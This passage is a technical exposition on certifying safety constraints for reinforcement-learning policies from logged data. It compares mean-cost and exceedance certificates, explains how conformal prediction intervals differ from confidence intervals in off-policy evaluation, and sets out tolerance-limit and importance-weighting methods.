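In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) tried to certify both kinds of limit on the same logs, from 15 tasks in the DSRL benchmark. Their method scores each logged episode for safety, selects the episodes that score above a threshold and trains a policy to imitate them. To test possible thresholds, they randomly draw 200 episodes from the log and label each as within or over budget.

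The unsafe-fraction certificate supports the claim that at most 25% of the selected episodes are over budget. The mean-cost certificate supports the claim that the selected episodes' average cost is within the budget, and it requires the actual costs instead of yes-or-no labels. Both use tests with an error rate of at most 10%. If the evidence is too weak, the method issues no certificate.

With 200 labels, the unsafe-fraction certificate succeeded on four of the 15 tasks. The mean-cost certificate succeeded only on PointGoal1, a navigation task, and in just 5 to 8% of repeated draws of 200 episodes. The unsafe-fraction certificate succeeded in 65% of draws on the same task.

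Much of the difference comes from the range of possible costs. The strictest threshold selects 15% of the log, so it includes only about 30 of the 200 labelled episodes. With 30 labels, the unsafe-fraction test passes if no more than four episodes are over budget, however high their costs. A bound on the mean has to allow for very high-cost episodes that the sample missed. Even if no episode could cost more than 100, Hoeffding's inequality would add about 20 to the sample average, which is most of a budget of 25.

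The comparison also depends on how lenient the 25% limit is. When Haroon and Fleming lowered it to 5%, the unsafe-fraction certificate succeeded on none of the tasks.

The 10% error rate limits the share of all draws, including those that produce no certificate, in which the procedure issues a false one. It doesn't limit the share of issued certificates that are false. On the Ant task, fewer than 1% of draws produced an unsafe-fraction certificate, and every one of those certificates was false. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting a certificate with an estimate of how often the procedure would issue one.

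Both certificates apply to the training set, not the policy trained on it. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were over budget, but the policies trained on them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20.

To certify the policies themselves, Haroon and Fleming had to run them. They trained five policies per task and ran each for 2,000 new episodes to bound its expected cost. On ten of the 15 tasks, the 90% upper bound was within the budget for all five policies. They also bounded the exceedance probability for each task, using 100 episodes from each policy.

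Some of these policies resemble Policy B. On PointGoal2, a harder navigation task, the upper bound on the expected cost was at most 24.0 for every policy, just within the budget of 25. Yet about 29% of the observed episodes were over budget, and the upper bound on the exceedance probability was 31.8%. On PointCircle1, one trained policy was a milder version of Policy A, with a median cost of only 14 but a mean above the budget of 25.

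## Why off-policy papers confuse prediction with estimation of the mean

Haroon and Fleming distinguished their bounds on the mean from their bounds on the exceedance probability. Some papers on off-policy evaluation instead describe an interval for a single episode as an interval for the mean. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) is a good example because its mathematics is sound and only the description is wrong. It extends the weighted conformal method of Taufiq and colleagues from single decisions to whole episodes.

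### Moving the interval with the policy

Each episode in the log has a starting state x and a return y, the sum of its rewards. A model trained on part of the log predicts a low and a high quantile of the return for each starting state. The usual conformal score is symmetric between the two ends of this range, so the method adds the same margin to each. This keeps the interval centred on the behaviour policy's returns, even when the target policy's returns are quite different.

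Suppose the predicted range is 40 to 60, but the target policy's returns are mostly between 70 and 90. If one score adjusts both ends, raising the top by 30 to reach 90 also lowers the bottom by 30, so the interval runs from 10 to 90. Foffano and colleagues use a separate score for each end, so the lower end can move up to 70 while the upper end moves up to 90. Each end may fail with probability α/2, so the whole interval fails with probability at most α. A simpler version skips the predicted range and uses the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the reweighted returns.

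The researchers considered three ways to learn the weights, which are importance ratios averaged over episodes with the same start and return. One was to simulate episodes from a learned model, but this was slow and rarely produced the exact return they needed. Another was to train a neural network to predict the ratio, but in long episodes most ratios are close to zero and a few are very large, so the network tends to output zero. The third and simplest, which they used in their experiments, was to average the ratios in the training log for each combination of start and return. This works only when the start and the return each take a limited number of values.

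The test problem was a shop that can store up to 10 items and decides each day how many to order before it knows the demand. The behaviour policy ordered at random 40% of the time and otherwise made the optimal choice. The target policies ordered at random between 15% and 65% of the time. With 20-day episodes and a 90% target, the symmetric method kept its coverage for every target policy, but its intervals grew longer as the target policy differed more from the behaviour policy. The methods that set each end of the interval separately gave shorter intervals and still covered well.

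A baseline that estimated quantiles by importance sampling and bootstrapping lost coverage quickly as the policies diverged. With 40-day episodes, its coverage reached 90% only when the policies were almost the same. For the target policy with 15% random orders, an episode in which every order is optimal has an importance ratio of about 450 after 20 days and 200,000 after 40.

### The quantity inside the interval

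Foffano and colleagues introduce the problem as learning a policy's expected total reward. They then say that they want an interval for the value function, V(x), which is the expected return from start x. They even define the outcome Y in the conformal method as V(X). Shortly afterwards, however, y is the sum of the rewards in one episode, and their coverage result is

P(Y ∈ Ĉ(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where Ĉ(X) is the interval, and X and Y are the start and return of a new episode under the target policy.

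Y cannot be the value function in this result. The log contains returns but no expected returns, so there would be no calibration outcomes to rank. The weights would also fail, because V(x) is a fixed number under each policy for a given start x. If the two policies have different values there, the behaviour policy gives the target policy's value zero probability, and computing the weight would require dividing by zero.

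The theorem therefore holds for the return that an episode earns, and only the description is wrong. In the results section, the researchers correctly call their intervals prediction intervals for the cumulative return. Their baseline also estimates quantiles of the return, so they can fairly compare its intervals with their own. The error reappears in their account of earlier work, where they say that Dietterich and Hostetler predict the expected value of trajectories, although those intervals are for individual trajectories.

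### Why length is a poor comparison

A valid prediction interval need not contain the mean. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) proves more generally that if an outcome falls in some region with probability at most α, there is a valid 1 − α prediction set that excludes the whole region. Policy A costs more than 5 in only 4% of episodes, so an interval containing only 5 is valid at 95%. The policy's mean cost is 44.8, so anyone who read the interval as a statement about the mean would wrongly conclude that the policy was within a budget of 25.

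The opposite can also happen. Suppose Policies A and B each produce 400 episodes in exactly the expected proportions. In the table below, the confidence intervals use the normal approximation, and the prediction intervals run from the lowest cost to the conformal limit.

| | 95% confidence interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 25.7 to 63.9 | 5 to 5 |
| Policy B | 13.8 to 18.2 | 5 to 60 |

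Policy B's confidence interval covers its expected cost but contains none of its episode costs, which are all either 5 or 60. The prediction interval is about 13 times as long. For Policy A, the prediction interval is shorter than the confidence interval. These differences come from the shapes of the two cost distributions and don't show which method is better.

*PERRY* nevertheless compares intervals with different targets, and ranks as best the shortest one that contains the value function at a given starting state. In its version of the inventory problem, the interval from the method of Foffano and colleagues has a length of 8,550, and *PERRY*'s own conformal interval has a length of 5,532. A bootstrap interval for the value function is only 521 long but misses the true value. The method of Foffano and colleagues, however, has to cover the return of a single episode, so its interval may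 be long simply because returns vary a lot.

In the comparison, *PERRY* also wrongly marks an interval from 1,750 to 1,940 as containing a true value of 1,990 for a simulated running robot.

### A band for differences

Fixing the problem in *PERRY* would take more than a better description. Its conformal method, CP-Gen, pairs each real episode with synthetic episodes that a learned model generates from the same start. It calculates the difference in return for each pair, then uses weighted conformal prediction to find a band that contains most differences under the target policy. *PERRY* adds this band to the model's average return and presents the result as a confidence interval for the value function.

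The theorem guarantees that the band contains the difference for a new pair with probability at least 1 − α, minus an allowance for errors in the weights. A band can contain most of the differences without containing their average, so this guarantee is not sufficient for the average, although *PERRY* argues that it is because the value function is itself an expectation.

Suppose the model misses Policy A's expensive episodes and always predicts a cost of 5. The real cost minus the synthetic cost is then 0 in 96% of pairs and 995 in the rest. With a large log, the 90% band for this difference contains only 0, and adding the band to the model's average gives 5, far below the true mean of 44.8.

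The interval is not guaranteed to cover single episodes either. If the model were perfect, the difference would be 0 in 92% of pairs and 995 or −995 in about 4% each. The 90% band would again contain only 0. Adding it to the model's average would now give 44.8, which is the correct mean but not the cost of any episode. (These two-valued costs break *PERRY*'s smoothness assumptions, but spreading them out slightly would lead to much the same result.)

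*PERRY*'s other method, DR-PPI, does produce a confidence interval for the mean over all starts. It estimates that mean from synthetic episodes, corrects the estimate with reweighted real episodes, and uses a normal approximation to compute the interval.

### Where the confusion comes from

Some of the confusion is in the vocabulary. Foffano and colleagues use "value function" for an expectation but "the value of a given trajectory" for the sum of rewards in one episode. In their abstract, the interval contains the policy's "true reward", which could mean either. The symbol J is also used for both. Shi writes J(π) for a policy's expected return, while *PERRY* uses J(τ) for the return of one episode.

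The symbol 1 − α is also ambiguous. In *PERRY*, it is a probability over the data and a new pair of episodes in the theorem for CP-Gen, but over the data alone in the theorem for DR-PPI. Bourigault and Bourigault avoid this by using separate symbols for the share of requests that must stay within budget and the chance of wrongly certifying a policy. They also state that a tail budget and a confidence level "play different roles".

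Papers about individual patients can confuse two changes of target. One replaces the average over all patients with the average over patients who start in the same condition. The other replaces an average with one patient's outcome. The two kinds of result can look alike because both depend on the patient's starting condition. Zhang and colleagues also want results for individuals, but explicitly separate the mean response from the response itself.

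The calculations also have a lot in common. Chen and colleagues describe the importance ratio of a whole episode as a single quantity that one can use to answer any question about averages over episodes. Prediction limits and estimates of the mean both use these ratios and start from the same log and the same two policies.

Off-policy evaluation has traditionally been about the mean, so readers tend to expect an interval to be for the mean. Steier defines the task as estimating a policy's value and says that an interval shows how uncertain that estimate is. Every interval in Shi's survey is for the expected return. The survey's table of methods includes no conformal methods, although Shi co-wrote the conformal paper with Zhang.

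Papers on conformal prediction sometimes use the same language. Gan and colleagues correctly define their target as the return from a new starting state, but they write in their introduction that, in off-policy problems, prediction intervals "gauge the reliability of point estimation". The width of a prediction interval is a poor measure of that reliability. For Policy B, the width stays the same however precise the estimate of the mean becomes. For Policy A, with only 50 episodes, the 90% prediction limit equals 5 in about 95% of samples, which looks very precise, but the standard error of the estimated mean is 28.

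Test problems can hide the mistake. If every episode from a given start has nearly the same return, a good interval for the return is also a good interval for its mean. *PERRY* describes the running robot as a deterministic environment, so any variation from a given start must come from the policy. Bell-shaped returns can also hide the mistake, because the mean is in the middle of the prediction interval. A skewed distribution such as Policy A's is a much better test.

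### How to tell which interval a paper gives

One way to tell a confidence interval for the mean from a prediction interval is to imagine that the log grows without limit. A good confidence interval shrinks to a point, while a prediction interval usually doesn't. Policy A is a bad choice for this test because its prediction interval also shrinks to a point, though not to the mean. An interval that doesn't shrink could also be a cautious bound on the mean, since some valid bounds, including UnO's, are not guaranteed to converge to the true value.

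The coverage experiment is often more informative. To test a prediction interval, researchers check whether it contains the outcomes of new episodes, as Zhang and colleagues did with held-out users. To test a confidence interval, they need the true mean, usually from many simulated episodes. They also need to repeat the procedure on many logs, because a single log gives one interval, which either contains the mean or doesn't, however many test episodes are available.

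*PERRY* tests CP-Gen as a confidence interval. The intervals contained the true value in 92% to 98% of runs across four problems, and the target was 95%. Each problem had only 25 or 50 runs, so the standard error was at least 3 percentage points. This is some evidence that CP-Gen can work as a confidence interval on those problems, but its theorem is about differences between pairs of episodes and doesn't explain the result.

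The probability statement usually shows whether an interval is for predicting a single return or estimating the mean. Foffano and colleagues specify that their probability is over the calibration data and the start and return of a new episode, so their result is a prediction interval, regardless of the term used in the introduction. In *PERRY*'s theorem for DR-PPI, the interval is random but the quantity inside it, the policy's expected return, is fixed, so it is a confidence interval.

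## From a conformal limit to a bound on a quantile

A conformal limit is a prediction limit, but a regulator needs a confidence bound on a property of the policy. If the calibration episodes are independent runs of that policy, a team can convert the limit into such a bound exactly.

### How coverage varies between logs

Once computed from a log, a limit has a fixed coverage, the share of future episodes that cost no more than the limit. A different log would have given a different limit with a different coverage. Suppose the limit is C₍ₖ₎, the k-th lowest of n costs, and no two costs are equal.

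Choose any share t and let q be the t-quantile of the cost, so that each episode has probability t of costing q or less. The coverage of C₍ₖ₎ is at most t exactly when C₍ₖ₎ ≤ q, which happens when at least k of the n costs are q or less. The number of such costs is binomial, so

P(coverage ≤ t) = Σ (n choose j) tʲ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, …, n.

The cost distribution has dropped out of the formula. Differentiating with respect to t gives the density

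n!/[(k − 1)!(n − k)!] × tᵏ⁻¹(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

which is the beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the probability from the rank argument. The conformal guarantee therefore fixes the average coverage over all possible logs, and the beta distribution shows how far a single log can fall from that average.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives an example with 30 calibration points and a 90% target. The limit is the 28th-lowest value, so the coverage follows a Beta(28, 3) distribution. Coverage is below 85% for about 15% of calibration sets and below 80% for about 4%. If a team calibrates once and keeps its limit, its coverage is a single draw from this distribution.

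The spread shrinks with more data. For a 95% limit from 1,000 episodes, the standard deviation of the coverage is 0.7 percentage points, so most logs give a coverage between 93.6% and 96.4%. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2018; first published in 2012) reports a test on real data in which a model had to tell spam from other email. Over eight random splits, each with 999 calibration emails and a 5% target error rate, the error rate on 1,000 test emails ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. Some of that range comes from chance variation in the test emails.

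The beta result is much older than conformal prediction. Hulsman traces it to a 1941 paper by Samuel Wilks on tolerance limits. Wilks showed that, for samples of a continuous quantity, the coverage of an interval between two ranked observations depends only on their ranks. Abraham Wald extended the method to several quantities at once in 1943, and John Tukey extended it to regions of any shape in 1947. Vovk connected this work to split conformal prediction by applying Wilks's limits to the calibration scores. The same beta distribution therefore applies when the limit varies with the starting state.

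Hulsman shows that with ties, the coverage is at least as high as a beta-distributed quantity would be, so a guarantee based on the beta distribution remains valid but may be conservative. Dependence between episodes is a more serious problem. A log with many passages from the same few stormy days holds less information than its size suggests, and Ramos and colleagues show that such clustering changes the distribution of coverage.

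### Why a 95% limit within budget is not a 95% certificate

The 95% in a 95% conformal limit describes average coverage and is not a level of confidence. A team that certifies a policy whenever this limit is within the budget therefore cannot tell the regulator, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of episodes exceed the budget.

The limit C₍ₖ₎ is at most the budget d exactly when at least k of the n logged episodes cost d or less, so the policy passes if no more than n − k episodes overrun. With 19 episodes, k is 0.95 × 20 = 19, and the policy passes only if no episode overruns. A policy that overruns just over 5% of the time passes with probability almost 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38, whereas a 95% certificate would allow at most 0.05.

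With 1,000 episodes, k is 951 (0.95 × 1,001 = 950.95, rounded up), so a policy passes with up to 49 overruns. A policy with a true overrun rate just over 5% averages about 50 overruns, so it passes nearly half the time. The table gives the probability of passing for several overrun rates.

| Episodes | Just over 5% | 6% | 10% | 20% (Policy B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 38% | 31% | 14% | 1.4% |
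| 100 | 44% | 28% | 2.4% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 49% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

More data make it easier to reject a policy that is clearly over the limit. For policies close to the limit, more data raise the chance of a false certificate toward 50%, because even with a large log, the conformal limit falls below the 95% quantile about as often as above it.

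With only 19 episodes, the rule is a weak test of whether a policy meets the 5% limit. Policy A meets it, overrunning in 4% of episodes, but passes the test only 46% of the time, which is not much more often than a policy that narrowly fails the limit.

### Choosing a higher rank

To get a valid certificate, the team needs a rank high enough that the limit seldom falls below the 95% quantile. For a general share ε and error rate δ, it chooses the lowest k that satisfies

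P(at most n − k overruns in n episodes, each with probability ε) ≤ δ.

The limit C₍ₖ₎ is then a confidence bound on the (1 − ε)-quantile, or in other words a tolerance limit.

The highest possible rank is k = n, where the condition becomes (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. This is the earlier condition for a log without overruns, and it requires at least 59 episodes when ε and δ are both 5%. The largest of 59 costs is therefore a 95% confidence bound on the 95% quantile, and with fewer episodes no rank is high enough.

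For 1,000 episodes, Hulsman's tables allow 38 costs above the limit, so the rank is 962. If the true overrun rate is 5%, the chance of 38 or fewer overruns is 4.3%. Rank 961 would allow 39 overruns, and the chance of 39 or fewer is 6.0%. Moving the limit from rank 951 to rank 962 thus reduces the chance of a false certificate from 48% to 4.3%.

The higher rank also makes it harder for a good policy to pass. With 1,000 episodes, Policy A passes 93% of the time at rank 951 but only 41% at rank 962. A team could instead keep the limit at rank 951 and make the weaker claim, calculated by Hulsman, that with 95% confidence at most 6.18% of future episodes will exceed it. For the ordinary 95% limit from 100 episodes, the corresponding bound is 8.92%.

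*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) calls this choice of rank the small-sample beta correction and adapts it to a fixed number of future cases, such as a clinic's next 100 patients. Zwart simulated a million calibration sets of 500 outcomes, with a 90% target. With the ordinary limit, at rank 451, more than 10 of the next 100 outcomes exceeded the limit for 41.5% of the sets. With the limit at rank 467, this happened for 9.5% of the sets, within the 10% that Zwart allowed.

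### Fixing the rank in advance

C₍₉₆₂₎ is at most 25 exactly when the log contains at most 38 overruns, so for a given budget the tolerance limit gives the same answer as the binomial bound on the exceedance probability. The tolerance limit is more useful when nobody has set a budget yet, because it shows what budget the policy could meet.

The team must choose the rank before it sees the costs, because the beta distribution applies to a fixed rank and not to one chosen for its cost. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, found a similar mistake in an earlier paper, which used the number of violations in its data to set the conformal error rate.

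The binomial bound avoids this problem because it takes the observed number of overruns as its input, but the budget must be fixed in advance. Vovk points out that the two guarantees have almost the same formula, but one uses the number of errors expected at the chosen level and the other uses the number observed.

A team that chooses the rank afterwards can make the guarantee hold for every rank at once. Dietrich and colleagues do this by dividing the error rate δ by n + 1. They compared the binomial and conformal methods on reachable sets (estimates of all the states a system might enter) for a simulated chaotic oscillator, and required a failure probability of one in a billion. With 1,500 test samples, the average bound on the share of outcomes outside the set was 2.26% from the binomial method and 2.80% from the conformal one. With 15,000 samples, the bounds were 0.73% and 0.84%.

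### When only the average coverage is known

The beta distribution applies to split conformal prediction with independent episodes. Other methods may guarantee only that coverage is high enough on average. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, restate that guarantee in terms of the miscoverage M, the share of future episodes that exceed the limit from a given log. M varies from log to log, but its average is at most α.

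Markov's inequality turns this into a statement about individual logs. If M were above ε in more than a share α/ε of logs, those logs alone would raise its average above ε × α/ε = α. Therefore

P(M > ε) ≤ α/ε.

To make this probability at most δ, a team can set α = εδ. With ε and δ both at 5%, α is 0.25%, so the team needs a 99.75% prediction limit to get a 95% confidence bound on the 95% quantile.

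This rule cannot be improved without more information about the method. In Lizotte and Tahmasebi's example, coverage is 100% in half of all samples and 90% in the other half. Average miscoverage is then 5%, and the share of samples with 10% miscoverage is the largest that the inequality allows.

For split conformal prediction, though, the exact rank is much better. Vovk also gives a simpler formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that is in between. It says that an ordinary conformal limit with error rate α has miscoverage of at most

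α + √(ln(1/δ)/2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. A team can therefore subtract the square root from its target and use an ordinary conformal limit at the lower error rate. The table compares the ranks for ε = δ = 5%.

| Episodes | Ordinary 95% limit (no certificate) | Exact rank | Hoeffding | Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 57 | 59 | none | none |
| 100 | 96 | 99 | none | none |
| 1,000 | 951 | 962 | 990 | 999 |
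| 10,000 | 9,501 | 9,537 | 9,624 | 9,976 |

Markov's rule needs at least 399 episodes to give a finite limit, compared with 59 for the exact rank. It also remains more conservative as the log grows, because its limit approaches the 99.75% quantile, while the exact and Hoeffding limits both approach the 95% quantile. For Policy A, the 95% quantile is 5 and the 99.75% quantile is 1,000. With enough data, a team would almost certainly certify Policy A for a budget of 25 if it used the exact rank, and almost certainly refuse to if it used Markov's rule.

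Markov's rule is still useful for methods whose coverage can vary more from log to log. Full conformal prediction, for example, uses all the data both to fit the model and to set the limit, instead of setting aside calibration episodes. Bian and Barber prove that when starting states vary continuously, there are model-fitting algorithms for which roughly a share α of logs give limits that cover almost no future episodes. The average guarantee still holds because the limits from the other logs cover almost all future episodes.

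This result is a worst case, using an algorithm built to produce it. The theorem shows that the share of bad logs is at least α − 6√(ln n/n). For α = 5%, this bound is above zero only when the log has more than about 174,000 episodes. The result still shows that a team cannot assume the beta distribution for every conformal method.

### From a tolerance limit to a prediction limit

In the other direction, Hulsman's coverage bound of (1 − ε)(1 − δ) means a tolerance limit's average miscoverage is at most ε + δ − εδ, or 9.75% when ε and δ are both 5%.

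This bound holds for any method of setting a tolerance limit, even one whose limit covers no future episodes whenever it misses its target. When a rank-based limit misses its target, it usually does so only narrowly, so its actual coverage is much higher than the bound. The 962nd-lowest of 1,000 costs covers the next episode with probability 962/1,001 = 96.1%, and the largest of 59 costs does so with probability 59/60 = 98.3%.

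### Limits that depend on the starting state

Many conformal methods give each starting state x its own limit, U(x). In the earlier shipping example, the limit was 13 for a calm day and 27 for a storm. If the team chooses a high enough rank for the scores, it can be confident that at most a share ε of episodes exceed their own limits. But the regulator asks about a single budget of 25, and some limits are higher.

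An episode that costs more than d must either exceed its own limit or have a limit above d. With the calibration data held fixed, this gives

P(C > d) ≤ P(C > U(X)) + P(U(X) > d),

where X is the starting state of a new episode. The beta distribution bounds the first term. The second is the share of starting states whose limit is above the budget, and a team can estimate it without running the policy, since it needs only a new sample of starting states such as weather and traffic reports. The sample must be new because the calibration episodes helped to set U.

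Suppose the team wants to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of episodes exceed a budget of 25. It could allow 3% for the first term and 2% for the second, with an error rate of 2.5% for each. With 1,000 calibration episodes, the binomial condition gives rank 981 for the scores. The team then calculates the limit for each of 1,000 new starting states and certifies the policy if at most 11 of the limits exceed 25.

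This is often a poor way to certify a policy, because the inequality counts every start with a limit above the budget as an overrun. If one day in ten is stormy, the second term is 10% and the policy fails, even if storms hardly ever push the cost above 25. Counting actual overruns avoids this problem, and with 1,000 episodes the policy could have up to 38 of them and still pass.

State-dependent limits are more useful for deciding when to run the policy. Suppose ships sail only if U(x) is at most 25. Any ship that sails and goes over budget must also have exceeded its own limit. If at most 5% of all possible passages would exceed their limits, then a ship sails and goes over budget on at most 5% of all days.

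The rate among the ships that actually sail can be higher, because the same overruns are spread over fewer passages. It is at most

ε / P(U(X) ≤ d).

If ships sail on 90% of days, the bound is 5%/0.9 = 5.6%. If they sail on only 10% of days, it is 50%, because all the failures could fall on those days. A team that needs a stricter guarantee for the passages it allows can test them separately. If U is already fixed and 59 new passages that satisfy the sailing rule all stay within budget, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such passages go over budget.

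## The same conversion when the data come from another policy

The exact conversion requires every logged episode to count equally. In the two-step ship example, 25% of logged passages cost 0, compared with 72% under the target policy. The next passage is much more likely to rank in the lowest-cost quarter of the log than in the rest, so its rank is no longer uniform. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains the opposite case, where the log has too many low-scoring examples and an unweighted limit is too low.

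Weighted conformal prediction corrects the average coverage, but the coverage from a single log still varies around that average by an amount that depends on the importance ratios. Suppose that about 50 of 1,000 logged episodes could have come from the target policy and have a ratio of 20, while the rest have a ratio of 0. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that coverage still follows the beta distribution, but with 50 episodes instead of 1,000. The coverage of a 95% limit then has a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 1,000 episodes from the target policy.

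With other ratios, the coverage doesn't follow a beta distribution. Pournaderi proves that it is approximately normal in large logs, with a variance that depends on which episodes have the high ratios. The variance is greatest when the target policy's highest-cost episodes also have the highest ratios, because a few heavily weighted episodes then determine the limit.

Taufiq and colleagues (2022) left open the question of what coverage a single calibration set gives when the distribution changes. Most relevant results concern covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome does not. A change of policy is a covariate shift if the input is the complete record of an episode, because the record determines the cost in the same way under both policies. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) gave bounds for weighted limits, but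 the bounds contain an unknown constant, so a team cannot use them to certify a policy.

### Converting the average guarantee

Markov's inequality still applies because it requires only the average coverage. For ε = δ = 5%, the team again sets α = εδ = 0.25% and computes a weighted 99.75% prediction limit.

The new episode's own weight has to go to infinity, and this determines how much data the method needs. If b is the largest possible ratio, a team can use b as the weight of every new episode. This gives one limit for all of them, and it is never lower than the limit from an episode's actual weight. The limit is finite if

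b / (w₁ + … + wₙ + b) ≤ α.

The weights have an expected value of 1, so their sum is about n. The condition becomes n ≥ b(1 − α)/α, which is 399b for α = 0.25%. With b = 20, the team needs about 7,980 logged episodes.

### Keeping a sample from the target policy

Rejection sampling turns part of the log into a sample from the target policy. The team keeps each logged episode τ with probability ρ(τ)/b, using a fresh random number each time. The chance that the behaviour policy produces τ and the team then keeps it is

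P_β(τ) × ρ(τ)/b = P_π(τ)/b.

Adding this up over all episodes gives 1/b, the chance of keeping any given log entry. Dividing by that chance leaves P_π(τ), so the kept episodes are independent draws from the target policy. The exact rank rule from the previous section applies to them unchanged.

That rule needs at least 59 episodes, and a log must contain 59b episodes to leave that many on average. For b = 20, this is 1,180, less than a sixth of what the Markov conversion needs. But the number kept is random, and a log of 1,180 will often leave fewer than 59. A 95% chance of keeping at least 59 requires about 1,440.

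The difference remains in larger logs. With 8,000 logged episodes, the Markov limit is essentially the highest cost in the log. Rejection sampling keeps about 400 episodes and uses the 388th-lowest cost as its limit, so 12 of the kept episodes can exceed the budget without preventing a certificate.

*PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* uses rejection sampling for policies that make one decision, where the ratio is π(a|s)/β(a|s). The method needs no model of the outcomes. Because b is the same for every starting context, the kept episodes have the right mix of starting contexts. The matching method of Zhang and colleagues needs further weights to restore that mix. The paper proves that, if there are no ties, the confidence level approaches 1 − δ as the log grows, so the method is not overly conservative when the log is large.

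The main drawback is that the result depends on which episodes the random draw keeps, so two analysts with the same log can reach different decisions. A team must make the draw only once, since repeating it until the policy passes would invalidate the certificate.

### Uncertain ratios and the first experiments

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) combines rejection sampling with the binomial bound for image classifiers. The classifier gives a set of possible labels for each image, and a miss is an image whose true label is not in its set. The method chooses the smallest sets for which the binomial bound on the miss rate, computed from the images that rejection sampling keeps, is within the limit.

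They did not know the ratios, so they estimated an interval for each. They trained a second model to tell the original images from the new ones and used it to sort images into ten bins. Counting both kinds of image in each bin gave a lower and an upper bound on the ratio there. The method then uses the worst case, in which each image that the set misses gets its highest plausible ratio and every other image gets its lowest. Similarly, a team testing a cost limit would use the highest ratio for episodes above the limit and the lowest for those below it. If the intervals fail with probability δ_w and the binomial bound with probability δ_C, the certificate fails with probability at most δ_w + δ_C.

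The experiments required a miss rate of at most 10% with 99.999% confidence. In some, the calibration images came from six domains, such as sketches and photographs, while the new images came from only one. In others, the new images were digitally altered. The table gives averages over 100 trials.

| New images | Tolerance limit ignoring the shift | Weighted conformal | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
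| Sketches | 14.2% missed, 13 labels | 11.6% missed, 19 labels | 7.8% missed, 40 labels |
| Infographics | 36.3% missed, 36 labels | 11.4% missed, 165 labels | 7.8% missed, 216 labels |
| Altered photographs | 12.7% missed, 9 labels | 11.1% missed, 67 labels | 6.1% missed, 36 labels |

The new method met the 10% limit on all nine shifts. The comparison with weighted conformal prediction is not quite fair, because that method used single estimates of the ratios and guarantees only average coverage. The infographics also show that a valid certificate can give little information, since a set of 216 labels rules out only 129 of the 345 possibilities.

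Park and colleagues also tested a simpler method that needs only b. An episode is at most b times as likely under the target policy as under the behaviour policy, so

P_π(C > U) ≤ b × P_β(C > U).

A team can therefore ignore the individual ratios and certify the behaviour policy at ε/b. With b = 20, the limit is 0.25%, and certifying it takes 1,197 logged episodes without an overrun. The method was far too cautious on the images. For infographics, its sets contained all 345 labels.

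The intervals for the ratios are the weak point of the main method, because Park and colleagues chose the bins by a heuristic that doesn't guarantee valid intervals. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) derives valid intervals for a more structured change, in which the labels become more or less common but each label's examples look the same as before, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms stay the same. For policies, the best remedy is a log that records the probability of each action, because the ratios are then known exactly.

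### A limit that uses the whole log

Pournaderi's certificate keeps every episode with its weight and has no random step. The team takes a weighted quantile at a level slightly above 95%, namely 1 − ε + γ. The proof needs only one fixed point, the target policy's true 95% quantile q. For the limit to fall below q, the episodes that cost less than q must carry at least a share 1 − ε + γ of the total weight. This means that the average of

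Zᵢ = ρᵢ × (1{Cᵢ < q} − (1 − ε + γ))

is zero or more. But the mean of Zᵢ is at most −γ, since the target policy costs less than q in at most a share 1 − ε of episodes. A standard concentration inequality bounds the chance of such a large deviation, and the team chooses γ so that this chance is at most δ.

The required γ depends mainly on the average ratio among the 5% of target episodes where the ratio is highest, and less on b. In Pournaderi's example, one subgroup makes up 0.05% of the log but about 1% of the target population, and the two are otherwise nearly the same. The largest ratio is 21, while the average over the top 5% is 5.2. By Pournaderi's formula, about 670 logged episodes are enough for a finite limit, compared with 1,240 for rejection sampling. In the worst case for b = 20, the formula requires about 2,600.

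Simulations show the same pattern. In the subgroup example with 5,000 calibration points, a sharper version of the certificate gave prediction sets 10% wider than an uncorrected weighted quantile, and rejection sampling gave sets 18% wider. With a milder, more even shift (largest ratio about 4) and 2,000 calibration points, the sets were 13% and 10% wider, respectively. The uncorrected quantile, however, missed its target in about half of all calibration sets.

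Capping the ratios can save much more data when high ratios are rare. In the subgroup example, a cap of 1 changes the target distribution by about one percentage point. The team can allow for this by aiming for 4% overruns instead of 5%. Rejection sampling then keeps 99% of the log, and about 75 logged episodes are enough instead of 1,240. Capping works here only because the two populations differ so little. If the policies differ in most episodes, capping changes the target distribution by more than the full 5% allowed for overruns.

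### Reweighting whole episodes

For policies with many decisions, b is a product over the steps, so all these data requirements grow exponentially with the number of steps. The next table gives the smallest log that can produce a finite limit in the earlier coin example, with ε = δ = 5%. The last row is for Bourigault and Bourigault's direct bound on the overrun rate, assuming the log contains no overruns.

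| Method | b = 20 | 10 steps (b = 58) | 20 steps (b = 3,325) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, on average | 1,180 | 3,400 | 196,000 |
| Pournaderi's weighted limit | up to 2,600 | 7,100 | 111,000 |
| Markov conversion | 7,980 | 23,000 | 1.3 million |
| Weighted count of overruns | 3,400 | 9,900 | 572,000 |

At 20 steps, Pournaderi's limit needs the least data, because ratios near 3,325 are rare even under the target policy. But it still needs 111,000 episodes, far more than most hospitals could collect.

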